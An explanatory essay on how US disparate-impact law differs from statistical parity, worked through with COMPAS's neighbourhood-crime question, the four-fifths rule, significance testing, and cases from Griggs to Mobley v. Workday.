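# Disparate impact and statistical parity as tests of whether a risk-prediction feature is unfair

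## The neighbourhood question and the legal test applied to it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that courts, prisons and probation offices in the United States use to assess people accused or convicted of crimes. It uses a long questionnaire that includes the yes-or-no question "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?"

Tools of this kind use a prediction model to combine many facts about a person, called features, into scores. Some features differ sharply between racial groups. Neighbourhood crime is one, because Americans of different races often live in different places. A model that is never given a person's race can still pick up some information about it from such a feature, which then acts as a proxy for race.

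One objection to the neighbourhood question is that the feature is unfair if using the answer makes outcomes worse for a protected group (a group defined by a trait, such as race or sex, that anti-discrimination law covers). The objection relies on disparate impact, a doctrine of US law, and on statistical parity, the condition that each group receives a given decision at the same rate. People who raise it tend to treat the two as the same, but they differ once a legal claim is followed through all its stages.

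### What COMPAS does with the answer

The psychometrician Tim Brennan and the corrections professional Dave Wells developed COMPAS in the 1990s. The company equivant, which traded as Northpointe until January 2017, licenses it. In *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, Karp (2023) found recent sentencing cases in Wisconsin, California and Michigan in which the judge had access to COMPAS scores. Other agencies have used the scores to decide on pretrial release in Florida and New York, plan parole in California and assign prisoners to programmes in Massachusetts. The full assessment has 137 items and takes about an hour, including the interview, according to *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, from the US Justice Department's Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse.

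COMPAS produces a separate score for each of some two dozen scales, which are either risk scales or need scales. Risk scales predict something, such as a new offence. Need scales describe the person's circumstances, so that a probation officer can choose a suitable programme. Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), explains how a raw score on either kind becomes a number from 1 to 10. The company ranks the raw scores of a reference population, the norm group, and divides the ranking into ten parts of roughly equal size. A person's score is the number of the part their raw score falls into. Someone with a 4 on a risk scale therefore looks riskier than about 30% of the norm group and less risky than about 60%. On the risk scales, 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because scores are relative to the norm group, a low score for violence need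 not mean a low risk of violence if the norm group is made up of unusually violent offenders.

The raw score on each risk scale is a weighted sum. The inputs to the violence scale are current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, vocational and educational problems, and past failures under supervision. In the manual's example, a man of 51 with several arrests for violence, a first arrest at 33 and a clean record under supervision scores 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

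The neighbourhood question belongs to a need scale called Social Environment, whose scoring is simpler and much coarser. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists six yes-or-no items on the scale. The other five ask about gangs, drugs, weapons (two items) and friends or relatives who have been victims of crime. Raw scores run from 6 to 12, which fits one point for each no and two for each yes. About half of the 7,381 people in the general norm group had the minimum raw score. Under the manual's convention, a raw score that spans several tenths of the norm group is assigned to the lowest of them, so a person who answers no six times gets a final score of 1. If only the neighbourhood answer changes to yes, the raw score rises to 7 and the final score to 6, which changes the label from "unlikely" to "probable". A second yes, on any other item, raises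 the score to 8 and changes the label to "highly probable".

The same question also feeds Criminal Opportunity, a need scale that mixes neighbourhood crime with unemployment, boredom and drug-using friends. Northpointe does not list the question among the items for any of the risk scales. General recidivism draws on criminal history, vocational and educational problems, and drug problems. The scale for failure to appear in court includes how long the person has lived in the neighbourhood, but nothing about crime there. The *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) also lists criminal associates and juvenile delinquency for the general recidivism score, but not the neighbourhood. When a 2018 article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, the company replied in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six and that most of the 137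 items serve the need scales.

So the neighbourhood answer probably does not affect the recidivism score, but the public evidence cannot confirm this because the company treats its formulas as trade secrets. Karp looked for questions about attitudes and associates in the risk scales and found no sign of them, but added that nobody outside the company can be sure.

The answer can still reach a judge through the need scores, which score reports often print beside risk scores, under headings such as "Risk Assessment" and with labels such as "highly probable". Karp collected cases in which lawyers and judges mistook need scores for predictions. In one Wisconsin case, *State v. Samsa*, the court reasoned that high needs could serve to "determine and attempt to predict criminal behavior". Northpointe's guide warns against this reading, but Karp sees no reason to think that judges read the guide.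 When used as intended, a high score on Social Environment hardly leads to a penalty, since Northpointe suggests responding to it with help moving to a safer area. However, the manual concedes that this is one of the few scales that score matters outside the person's direct control.

The wording above comes from the 2009 item list and from a 2011 questionnaire that later became public. A slightly reworded version was still in the Northpointe software in May 2024, when a county office in New York State printed a form from it. Item 39 of that form, Livingston County's *Interview Questions*, is "Is there much crime where you generally live?", and it comes between a question about neighbours who carry weapons and one about gangs. The form bears the name of the software suite and not of COMPAS, so it is unclear which product it belongs to. According to equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments*, the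 company now offers both the standard COMPAS and a revision, COMPAS-R, which has fewer items and a simpler scheme of adding up points. No public list shows which customers' versions contain the question. From here on, "the neighbourhood safety item" means this question in either wording.

### Griggs and the two kinds of discrimination

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and it requires either intent or open classification. A tool that added two points for being black would clearly qualify, as would one whose designer chose the neighbourhood safety item to raise black defendants' scores. Disparate impact does not require intent. Under this theory, a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others is unlawful unless it is justified and no less harmful alternative exists.

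The second theory goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power ran a steam plant in North Carolina and, until the mid-1960s, kept black employees in its Labor department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in any other department. In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma for every other department. On 2 July 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, it added two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension, and set the pass marks at the level of the median high-school graduate.

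Neither requirement mentioned race, but both favoured white people. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 18% of black men. On tests of this kind, at those pass marks, 58% of white people passed, compared with 6% of black people.

The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted the requirements in order to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not disturb that finding. It even noted in the company's favour that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the cost of schooling for employees without a diploma. The Court still ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Civil Rights Act covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer must show that a requirement is related to the job. Duke Power could not show this. It had introduced the requirements without serious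 study because, a vice-president testified, it judged that they would generally improve the workforce. Employees who had never met the requirements were doing their work satisfactorily and winning promotions.

The facts of *Griggs* make it an easy case. The company lost because the gap between 58 and 6 percent was large and nothing about the jobs justified the tests. A difference alone would not have been enough. Burger wrote that Congress had not promised anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that the statute forbids preference for a majority or a minority alike. The statute required employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

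### The three steps in the statute

*Griggs* interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the part that deals with employment. The test that grew out of it now stands in the statute itself, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), and a claim passes through it in this order:

1. The plaintiff shows that the employer uses a particular employment practice and that this practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
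2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Business necessity is the defence that a practice serves a sufficiently important legitimate purpose.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same purpose comparably well with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

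Plaintiffs usually use statistics to show disparate impact. HR-Guide's *EEO* explains that the plaintiff compares how groups fare under a practice, and that the employer may challenge the comparison before having to justify the practice. The practice can be a written test, an interview, a height requirement or a diploma requirement. Some states have copied this scheme. The Texas employment statute (text on FindLaw) has the same sequence of impact, justification and an alternative the employer refused.

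In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the plaintiff must then persuade the court that the justification is inadequate. Congress overturned that rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The employer must now prove that the practice is job-related and necessary, while the plaintiff must prove the disparity and the existence of a less discriminatory alternative.

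The 1991 Act also mattered because it put disparate impact theory into statute. Until then, the theory had existed only as judges' interpretation of Title VII (Didech, 2022, *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men*). The statute now defines the structure of the claim, so readers can check statements about what the doctrine requires against its text.

### Statistical parity and its neighbours

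Statistical parity comes from a different place, the technical literature on fair prediction, and it is a statement about rates alone. Let D = 1 stand for the favourable decision, such as release before trial, and let A and B be two groups. Parity holds when

P(D=1|A) = P(D=1|B),

that is, when the probability of release for a member of group A equals the probability of release for a member of group B. Each side of the equation is a selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The equation has no term for why the rates differ, for how well the decision predicts anything, or for what else the decision-maker might have done.

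Three more terms recur in arguments about COMPAS, and an invented example illustrates them. Suppose a court scores 100 defendants from each of two groups, releases all of them as an experiment, and records who is arrested again within two years. It then asks what would have happened if it had released only the people the tool labelled low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 80 |
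| of whom arrested again | 10 | 16 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| of whom arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Selection rate (release) | 50% | 80% |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The base rate is the share of a group recorded as having the outcome the tool predicts, which is 40 of 100 people in group A and 28 of 100 in group B. The court here counts arrests, which depend on where the police are as well as on who commits crimes. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were labelled high risk, which is 20 of 60 in group A and 8 of 72 in group B. A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate whatever their group. The tool in the example is calibrated, because in both groups 60% of those labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk were arrested again.

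Parity fails in this example because the release rates are 50% and 80%. The lower rate is 62.5% of the higher, which would also fail the four-fifths rule, a US agency rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Yet a label means the same thing for both groups. Whether the tool is fair depends on which of these facts one thinks should count, which the definitions don't determine.

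### Does the doctrine require parity?

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), a well-known paper on public attitudes to COMPAS, proposes eight properties of a feature that might lead people to judge its use fair or unfair, including its relevance, its reliability and whether the person chose it. The researchers asked survey respondents about ten COMPAS features and found that their judgments depended mostly on properties unrelated to discrimination. The seventh property is whether a feature causes disparity in outcomes. The researchers trace it to the doctrine of disparate impact in anti-discrimination laws that, in their words, "require statistical parity in outcomes" across groups such as races or sexes. They illustrate it with the neighbourhood safety item.

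The sentence is wrong as a statement of US law, and the numbers above are enough to show why. Title VII governs employers, not judges who set bail, but suppose for the sake of argument that its test applied here. Suppose also that group A is a protected group, that the tool uses the neighbourhood safety item, and that removing the item would raise group A's release rate from 50% to 58% and leave group B's at 80%. A plaintiff who proved this would have shown that a particular practice causes a disparity. That would decide the case if the law required parity. Under the statute, however, the court that uses the tool could still defend the item by showing that it helps, to a degree that matters, to predict who will be arrested again.

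The case can then end in several ways. The court may fail to justify the item, as Duke Power failed to justify its tests, and have to drop it, which leaves release rates at 58% and 80%. Or the court may justify the item, and the plaintiff may respond with a tool that predicts about as well from prior arrests alone and releases, say, 56% of group A. If the court refuses to switch, it loses, and the rates after the remedy are 56% and 80%. If the plaintiff finds no such tool, the item is lawful and the rates stay at 50% and 80%. The law does not make the two rates equal in any of these outcomes. Even a plaintiff who wins outright only gets one unjustified practice removed, and any gap due to other causes remains.

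The claim is partly right. A disparate-impact case normally opens with a comparison of selection rates, and equal rates are the natural baseline for measuring a disparity, so anyone who reads only that far into the doctrine will see parity as its standard. The error also does little harm to the survey, because Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to consider whether a feature leads to worse treatment for a protected group, and that question makes sense whatever the law requires. The harm comes when a later reader relies on the sentence to argue that the neighbourhood safety item is unlawful, or at least legally suspect, because it widens a racial gap. That argument wrongly assumes that the law forbids such gaps.

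A defender of parity can give up that premise and keep the conclusion on other grounds. They might argue that justice requires equal release rates after a history like the one behind *Griggs*, whatever Congress has enacted, or that the "business necessity" standard is too lenient on institutions. These are serious positions, but they need moral arguments. The legal doctrine cannot support them, because it deliberately allows justified disparities.

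The illustration is also factually weak, because Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe the neighbourhood safety item as an input to COMPAS's prediction of recidivism, while the maker's published item lists put it only in need scales. An item with no weight in a score causes no disparity in that score, even if groups answer it very differently. Before any question of justification arose, a plaintiff challenging the real tool would have to show that the item changes somebody's outcome, perhaps because a judge misreads a need score.

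The objection to the neighbourhood safety item therefore involves two questions. The first is the factual question of whether using the item widens the gap between groups in some actual decision, compared with the same decision made without it. The second is whether, if so, using it is wrong, given what it contributes to the prediction and what could replace it.

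## Measuring a disparity between groups

Whether the neighbourhood safety item widens a racial gap depends partly on how one measures the gap. Lawyers and statisticians use several measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions. Suppose a court detains 10% of the defendants in group A before trial and 20% of those in group B, and releases everyone else. This disparity is too small to investigate by one common standard, but by another, group B fares twice as badly as group A.

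### Differences and ratios

The simplest measure is the difference between the two selection rates, which here are release rates. Writing s_A and s_B for them,

s_A − s_B = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. The difference converts directly into people. If the court hears 1,000 defendants from each group, it detains 100 more members of group B than it would at group A's rate. The difference also has the same size whether one counts releases or detentions.

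Ratios lack that property. The ratio of release rates is

s_B / s_A = 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89,

while the ratio of detention rates is

(1 − s_B) / (1 − s_A) = 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.

If 90% of group A and 80% of group B are released and the rest are detained, group B's chance of release is 11% lower than group A's, and its chance of detention is twice as high. The two ratios differ so much because the same ten-point gap is a much larger fraction of group A's 10% detention rate than of its 90% release rate.

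When a benefit is scarce, a small difference in selection rates can produce a low ratio. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratio of black to white hiring rates is 0.75 at the selective employer and 0.81 at the other. For every 1,000 black applicants, the gap amounts to 5 jobs at the selective employer and 170 at the other, and Raghavan and Kim doubt that the selective employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

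Reporting both groups' detention rates is more informative than reporting only their ratio, because readers can calculate every other measure from the two rates. The ratio of 2 compares rates of detention, which is the harm in a bail decision, but it would also be 2 if the court detained one person in 1,000 from group A and two in 1,000 from group B.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold applies to the ratio of a group's selection rate to the highest group's rate. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978, set the threshold at 80%, and a lower ratio indicates adverse impact. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American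 Indian applicants. The last three rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the white rate, so only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact.

Nobody seems to have written down an official reason for choosing 80%. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the figure to guidance that California issued in 1972. They quote an account of the drafting, according to which some of those involved wanted 70% and others 90%. The drafters would have preferred a proper statistical test but thought the staff who enforced the guidance could not carry one out.

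Under the Guidelines, the ratio mainly determines whether an employer has to produce evidence. The employer normally has to validate a hiring process that has an adverse impact, which means showing that it measures or predicts job performance, but the agencies ask for no validation otherwise. They look first at the whole process, which the Guidelines call the "bottom line", and usually do not challenge its components if the whole process has no adverse impact. An employer with acceptable overall hiring rates would therefore seldom have to justify an individual question on its application form. The agencies make exceptions, for instance where a component prolongs the effects of past discrimination in assigning jobs.

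The Guidelines also allow exceptions to the 80% figure. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made a group's applicants unusual. Courts have applied the figure even more loosely. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which a ratio above 80% did not clear the employer, and others in which a ratio below 80% did not establish the plaintiff's case. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. The EEOC is close to withdrawing the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

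The invented court passes, since 0.89 is above 0.80, and it would keep passing until it detained more than 28% of group B. The rule is poor at detecting disparities in rare harms. A group with a detention rate of 20% or less can never fail the test, even if the court detains nobody from any other group, because the group's release rate is at least 80% and no other group's can exceed 100%.

The agencies address this problem in their *Questions & Answers* with the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, a policy that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of about 0.94 is well above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies would still find an adverse impact, because Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the figures come from a large national sample.

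### Statistical and practical significance

A ratio takes no account of how many people it describes. If the court had heard only 50 defendants from each group, it would have detained 5 and 10 of them, and a gap of that size could easily be luck. A significance test estimates how easily. It starts from the assumption that release has no connection with group membership, and compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone tends to produce:

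z = (s_A − s_B) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ].

In this formula, s is the combined release rate of both groups (0.85 in the example), and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in each group. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.016, so the gap of 0.10 is about 6.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a billion trials. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is 0.071 and the same gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Counting detentions instead of releases changes only the sign of z.

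In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in Texas, the Supreme Court suggested a threshold. It said that, in large samples, social scientists doubt that a selection was random if the result is more than two or three standard deviations from the expected one. (Courts usually say "standard deviations" where the formula above has standard errors.) The usual 5% significance level corresponds to 1.96 standard errors. In the example, the gap would reach that level with about 100 people in each group.

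The result also depends on the choice of test. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if the same number of detentions were distributed at random among the defendants. For the court with 50 defendants from each group, this probability is 26%, compared with 16% from the formula above. Neither result is significant, but Watkins and Chen cite a San Francisco case in which one side's expert found no significant disparity using Fisher's test, while the other side's expert found one using a chi-squared test.

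In a very large sample, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose a state court system detains 10% of group A and 10.5% of group B, with 30,000 defendants in each. The gap is about two standard errors, so it is statistically significant, but it amounts to one more detention per 200 defendants. Raghavan and Kim point out that a significant result can reflect a large sample as much as discrimination.

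Some courts therefore also ask about practical significance, meaning whether the gap is big enough to matter. There is no fixed formula for this. A court may use the four-fifths ratio or another measure, and in the arrest-record example the agencies used the ratio of disqualification rates. One could also count the people affected by multiplying the difference in rates by the size of the disadvantaged group, which gives 100 people in the larger version of the example and 5 in the smaller.

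### Who belongs in the comparison

Measuring a disparity requires deciding whom to count in the denominator of each rate. This choice was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Hazelwood, a school district outside St. Louis, had hired its first black teacher in 1969, and the government sued it for intentional discrimination. That is a disparate-treatment claim, but the statistics work the same way as in a disparate-impact claim. In the two school years from 1972 to 1974, 3.7% of the district's new teachers were black. The government compared this with the 15.4% of teachers who were black in the city and county of St. Louis together. The district wanted to exclude the city because the city's schools were trying to keep their staff 50% black. Without the city, the comparison figure was 5.7%.

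For a comparison with an outside population, the formula is

z = (x − np) / √[ np(1 − p) ],

where x is the number of black teachers hired, n the total number hired and p the share of black teachers in the pool. Hazelwood hired 15 black teachers out of 405. With p at 15.4% it should have hired about 62, and the shortfall is more than six standard deviations. With p at 5.7% the expected number is 23 and the shortfall is less than two. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to determine the right labour market. It did rule out the trial court's original comparison, between the district's black teachers and its black pupils, since pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs. Justice White, in an opinion printed with *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), agreed with the outcome but was uneasy that the courts had paid so little attention to who had actually applied.

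A court's risk tool raises the same issue. The invented court's rates cover only people who came before a judge. Suppose the police had already sent others home with a summons, 1,000 from group A and 250 from group B. The detention rates among everyone arrested are then 5% and 16%. The ratio of detention rates rises from 2 to 3.2, while the ratio of release rates barely changes, from 0.89 to 0.88. Rates for everyone arrested reflect the police's decisions as well as the judge's, so they suit a complaint about the whole system better than one about the tool.

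Developers who test a model before anyone uses it have even more freedom. They have to guess who the future applicants will be, and Raghavan and Kim note that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta. A firm that wants to pass the test can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its data, or keep the data set so small that no gap reaches statistical significance. Some tools have no obvious applicant pool. If software searches a jobs website and recommends ten profiles to a recruiter, nobody has applied, and the denominator of the selection rate might be everyone on the site or only the people in the right industry.

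### Where the cut-off falls

Risk tools usually produce a score, so there is no selection rate until someone decides which scores lead to which decision. Suppose the court's tool scores people from 1 to 10 and there are 1,000 defendants in each group. In group A, 20 people score 10, 100 score 8 or more, 300 score 5 or more and 600 score 3 or more. In group B, the numbers are 50, 200, 500 and 800. The table shows what happens as the court lowers the score at which it detains people.

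| Court detains at a score of | Released, A | Released, B | Difference | Ratio of release rates | Ratio of detention rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| 8 or more | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| 5 or more | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 3 or more | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 0.50 | 1.3 |

Each person's score is the same in every row, but the court passes the four-fifths rule if it detains people who score 8 or higher and fails it if it detains people who score 5 or higher. As the court becomes stricter, the disparity grows when measured by the ratio of release rates and shrinks when measured by the ratio of detention rates. Whether a stricter policy is more unequal therefore depends on the measure chosen.

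An institution that only wants to pass the test can therefore choose a cut-off that passes. Raghavan and Kim warn that such a cut-off may hide a ranking that strongly favours one group, and the ranking can still cause harm if someone uses it later in the process. There may also be no cut-off to test. A judge who reads a COMPAS score as one factor among many applies no fixed threshold, so a ratio computed at the border between "medium" and "high" would not describe that judge's decisions.

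### A rule of thumb mistaken for the law

The literature on fair prediction often treats the four-fifths rule as the legal definition of disparate impact. Watkins and Chen attribute much of this to a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less. The agencies had treated a low ratio as evidence, and only in employment, but the paper made it the definition for any yes-or-no decision. The paper also compared groups with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 60% of the majority and 80% of a minority, the agencies' ratio is 0.75, which indicates an adverse impact on the majority, but the paper's ratio is 1.33, which is above the 0.8 threshold and so shows no disparate impact.

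Watkins and Chen then looked at seven software tools for checking the fairness of models, using figures from February 2022. Six suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for one, Audit-AI, called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", and another, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to other quantities, such as false positive rates. Watkins and Chen put total downloads at more than 600,000, but over half were of Fairlearn, the one tool without the threshold. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* now warns users that misuse of the rule is very common.

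The survey shows that the mislabelling is widespread in software, but not that it has harmed anyone. Watkins and Chen say that they have no data on the effects and that it is hard to prove the 2015 paper caused the spread. They also say that Feldman and colleagues had described their choice of 0.8 as a notational convenience. The confusion has continued since the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) repeated, specifically about algorithms, that the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls it the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States.

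Raghavan and Kim are more concerned about developers designing models to meet the ratio. Firms that build hiring models often test them for gaps in selection rates, remove the features that contribute most to any gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The neighbourhood safety item is the kind of feature they would remove. But a model that scores people at random also passes every test of this kind. Raghavan and Kim want firms to also report, before using a model, how accurate it is, whether it is equally accurate for each group and whether it is calibrated. These properties are much harder to measure once the model is in use, because nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have performed.

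Comparisons of selection rates are still worth making. If a firm trains a model on the hiring decisions of prejudiced managers, the model may look accurate and calibrated simply because it reproduces their prejudice. A comparison of selection rates would still show the gap between groups, because it does not rely on those past decisions. It can also lead firms to look for a model that predicts equally well with a smaller disparity.

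The agencies preferred a fixed threshold to a significance test because, they argued in their *Questions & Answers*, a test will often fail to confirm even a large, real difference when an employer selects few people. For example, Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. They rightly call the disparity clearly more meaningful at the larger firm, but even there the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, so a court that insisted on the 5% level would dismiss both complaints. The four-fifths rule flags both disparities. It was also quick to apply, which mattered because the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year in 1978, by one estimate that Watkins and Chen cite. Even *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), which finds many ambiguities in the rule, grants that it is intuitively appealing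 and its arithmetic is straightforward.

These are good reasons for an agency to use the rule to decide which employers to look at, although a false alarm can force an employer to pay for an expensive validity study. They are weaker reasons to apply it to the risk tools that courts use. A large court system assesses thousands of defendants, so small samples are less of a problem, and the rule tends to miss disparities where detention is uncommon. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the invented court passes the rule even though it detains group B at twice the rate of group A, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain.

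## Tracing a disparity to a single feature

Statistical parity is a property of decisions, but the complaint about the neighbourhood safety item concerns one input to them. A court's release rates depend on everything in its risk tool, so a gap between two groups' rates does not show which input produced it. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must therefore name a particular practice and prove that it causes the disparity. Statisticians usually compare the tool with a version that lacks the input.

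Suppose a court's tool scores 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, and the court detains everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. Without the neighbourhood safety item, the court would detain 20 people in each group. The 20 people in group A and 60 in group B who live in high-crime areas answer yes to the item, which adds two points to their scores. Those points raise a quarter of them in each group from below the cut-off to at or above it. The item therefore adds 5 detentions in group A and 15 in group B, for totals of 25 and 35. It causes the entire gap of 10 percentage points, because the detention rates would be equal without it.

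### The particular practice

In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must tie a racial imbalance in a workforce to specific hiring practices, not just show that the imbalance exists. Congress overturned other parts of the decision in 1991 but largely kept this requirement, which applies to "each particular challenged employment practice". An employer who shows that a specific practice does not cause the disparity need not justify that practice.

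The statute makes one exception, which allows a court to treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff proves that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A memorandum that Congress adopted as the official legislative history on this point gives the example of *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a case about Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. A court may analyse those two requirements together because both were measures of strength.

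In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether a balanced final result can excuse one unequal component. A Connecticut agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test. Of the 48 black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%), a ratio of 0.68 between the pass rates. The agency then promoted 11 black and 35 white candidates from among those who had passed. These were 23% of all the black candidates who had taken the test and 14% of the white ones, so black candidates were 1.7 times as likely as white candidates to be promoted.

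Four black employees who had failed the test sued, and the agency cited its final figures in its defence. The Court rejected that defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects each employee's opportunity to compete, so an employer cannot make up for a discriminatory barrier by treating other members of the same group well. The federal agencies' "bottom line" policy, under which they usually take no action against an employer whose overall rates are acceptable, therefore guides only their own enforcement and is not a defence in court.

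Under *Teal*, an employer can still be liable for disparate impact when its final rates are equal, which is another way that disparate impact differs from parity. To see how this could apply to a risk tool, suppose the court's tool has other features that add 10 detentions in group A and none in group B. The tool then detains 35 people in each group, so parity holds exactly, but the neighbourhood safety item still adds three times as many detentions in group B as in group A. Under the reasoning in *Teal*, a claim remains possible if the item counts as a practice of its own, but not if the practice is the whole tool, because the total detentions show no disparity.

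### Is a feature a practice?

Nobody fails the neighbourhood safety item in the way that candidates failed the Connecticut test, which is one reason to doubt that a feature is a separate practice. The item only adds points, and most people who answer yes go free anyway. Justice Powell, dissenting in *Teal*, warned that employers could avoid the ruling by making the test score one factor in a single overall decision, which would then be unlawful only if the final decisions were unequal. A risk score combines its inputs in this way.

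On the other hand, the elements of a decision are much easier to separate when software makes it. Nobody can rerun a supervisor's decision with one of the reasons removed, but the owner of a model can delete an item and score everyone again. A plaintiff with access to the model would find it hard to argue that its elements are inseparable, and could reasonably be expected to identify the one that causes the disparity. A plaintiff without access has only the final scores, and may be able to bring a claim only by treating the whole model as the practice.

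The best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, has so far proceeded on the second basis. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its platform. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Mobley amended the complaint, and in July Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She identified the specific practice as the use of Workday's algorithmic tools to screen applicants (*Mobley v. Workday order*, 2024). Workday objected that the tools varied between employers, but Lin found it plausible that they had a "common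 component" that discriminated.

Mobley alleged that such tools can detect race through individual inputs such as a zip code, a college or membership of certain groups, and his own degree came from a historically black college. Lin used this allegation only to decide whether Workday's tools could have perceived his race and age, which mattered for his claim of intentional discrimination. She dismissed that claim because he alleged no facts suggesting intent. On disparate impact, she relied on the large number of rejections, their timing (one came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied) and allegations about biased training data and personality tests. At this early stage a plaintiff only has to make causation plausible, and she did not require Mobley to say how much of the disparity came from each input.

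Lin took the same approach to the age claim in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40. She treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" that applied to all of them, but left the company free to show later that the system does not work in a unified way. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* describes a June 2026 ruling that let one plaintiff allege that hiring tools infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. She is still challenging the screening tool, and the proxy only explains how the tool might disadvantage her.

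Workday now disputes that the case concerns a single practice. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. In November Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three products, which two companies built and trained on different data, and which each customer switches on and configures for itself. Workday has also argued that the age-discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim (HR Dive). The judge will hear the plaintiffs' request and Workday's motion on 9 March 2027.

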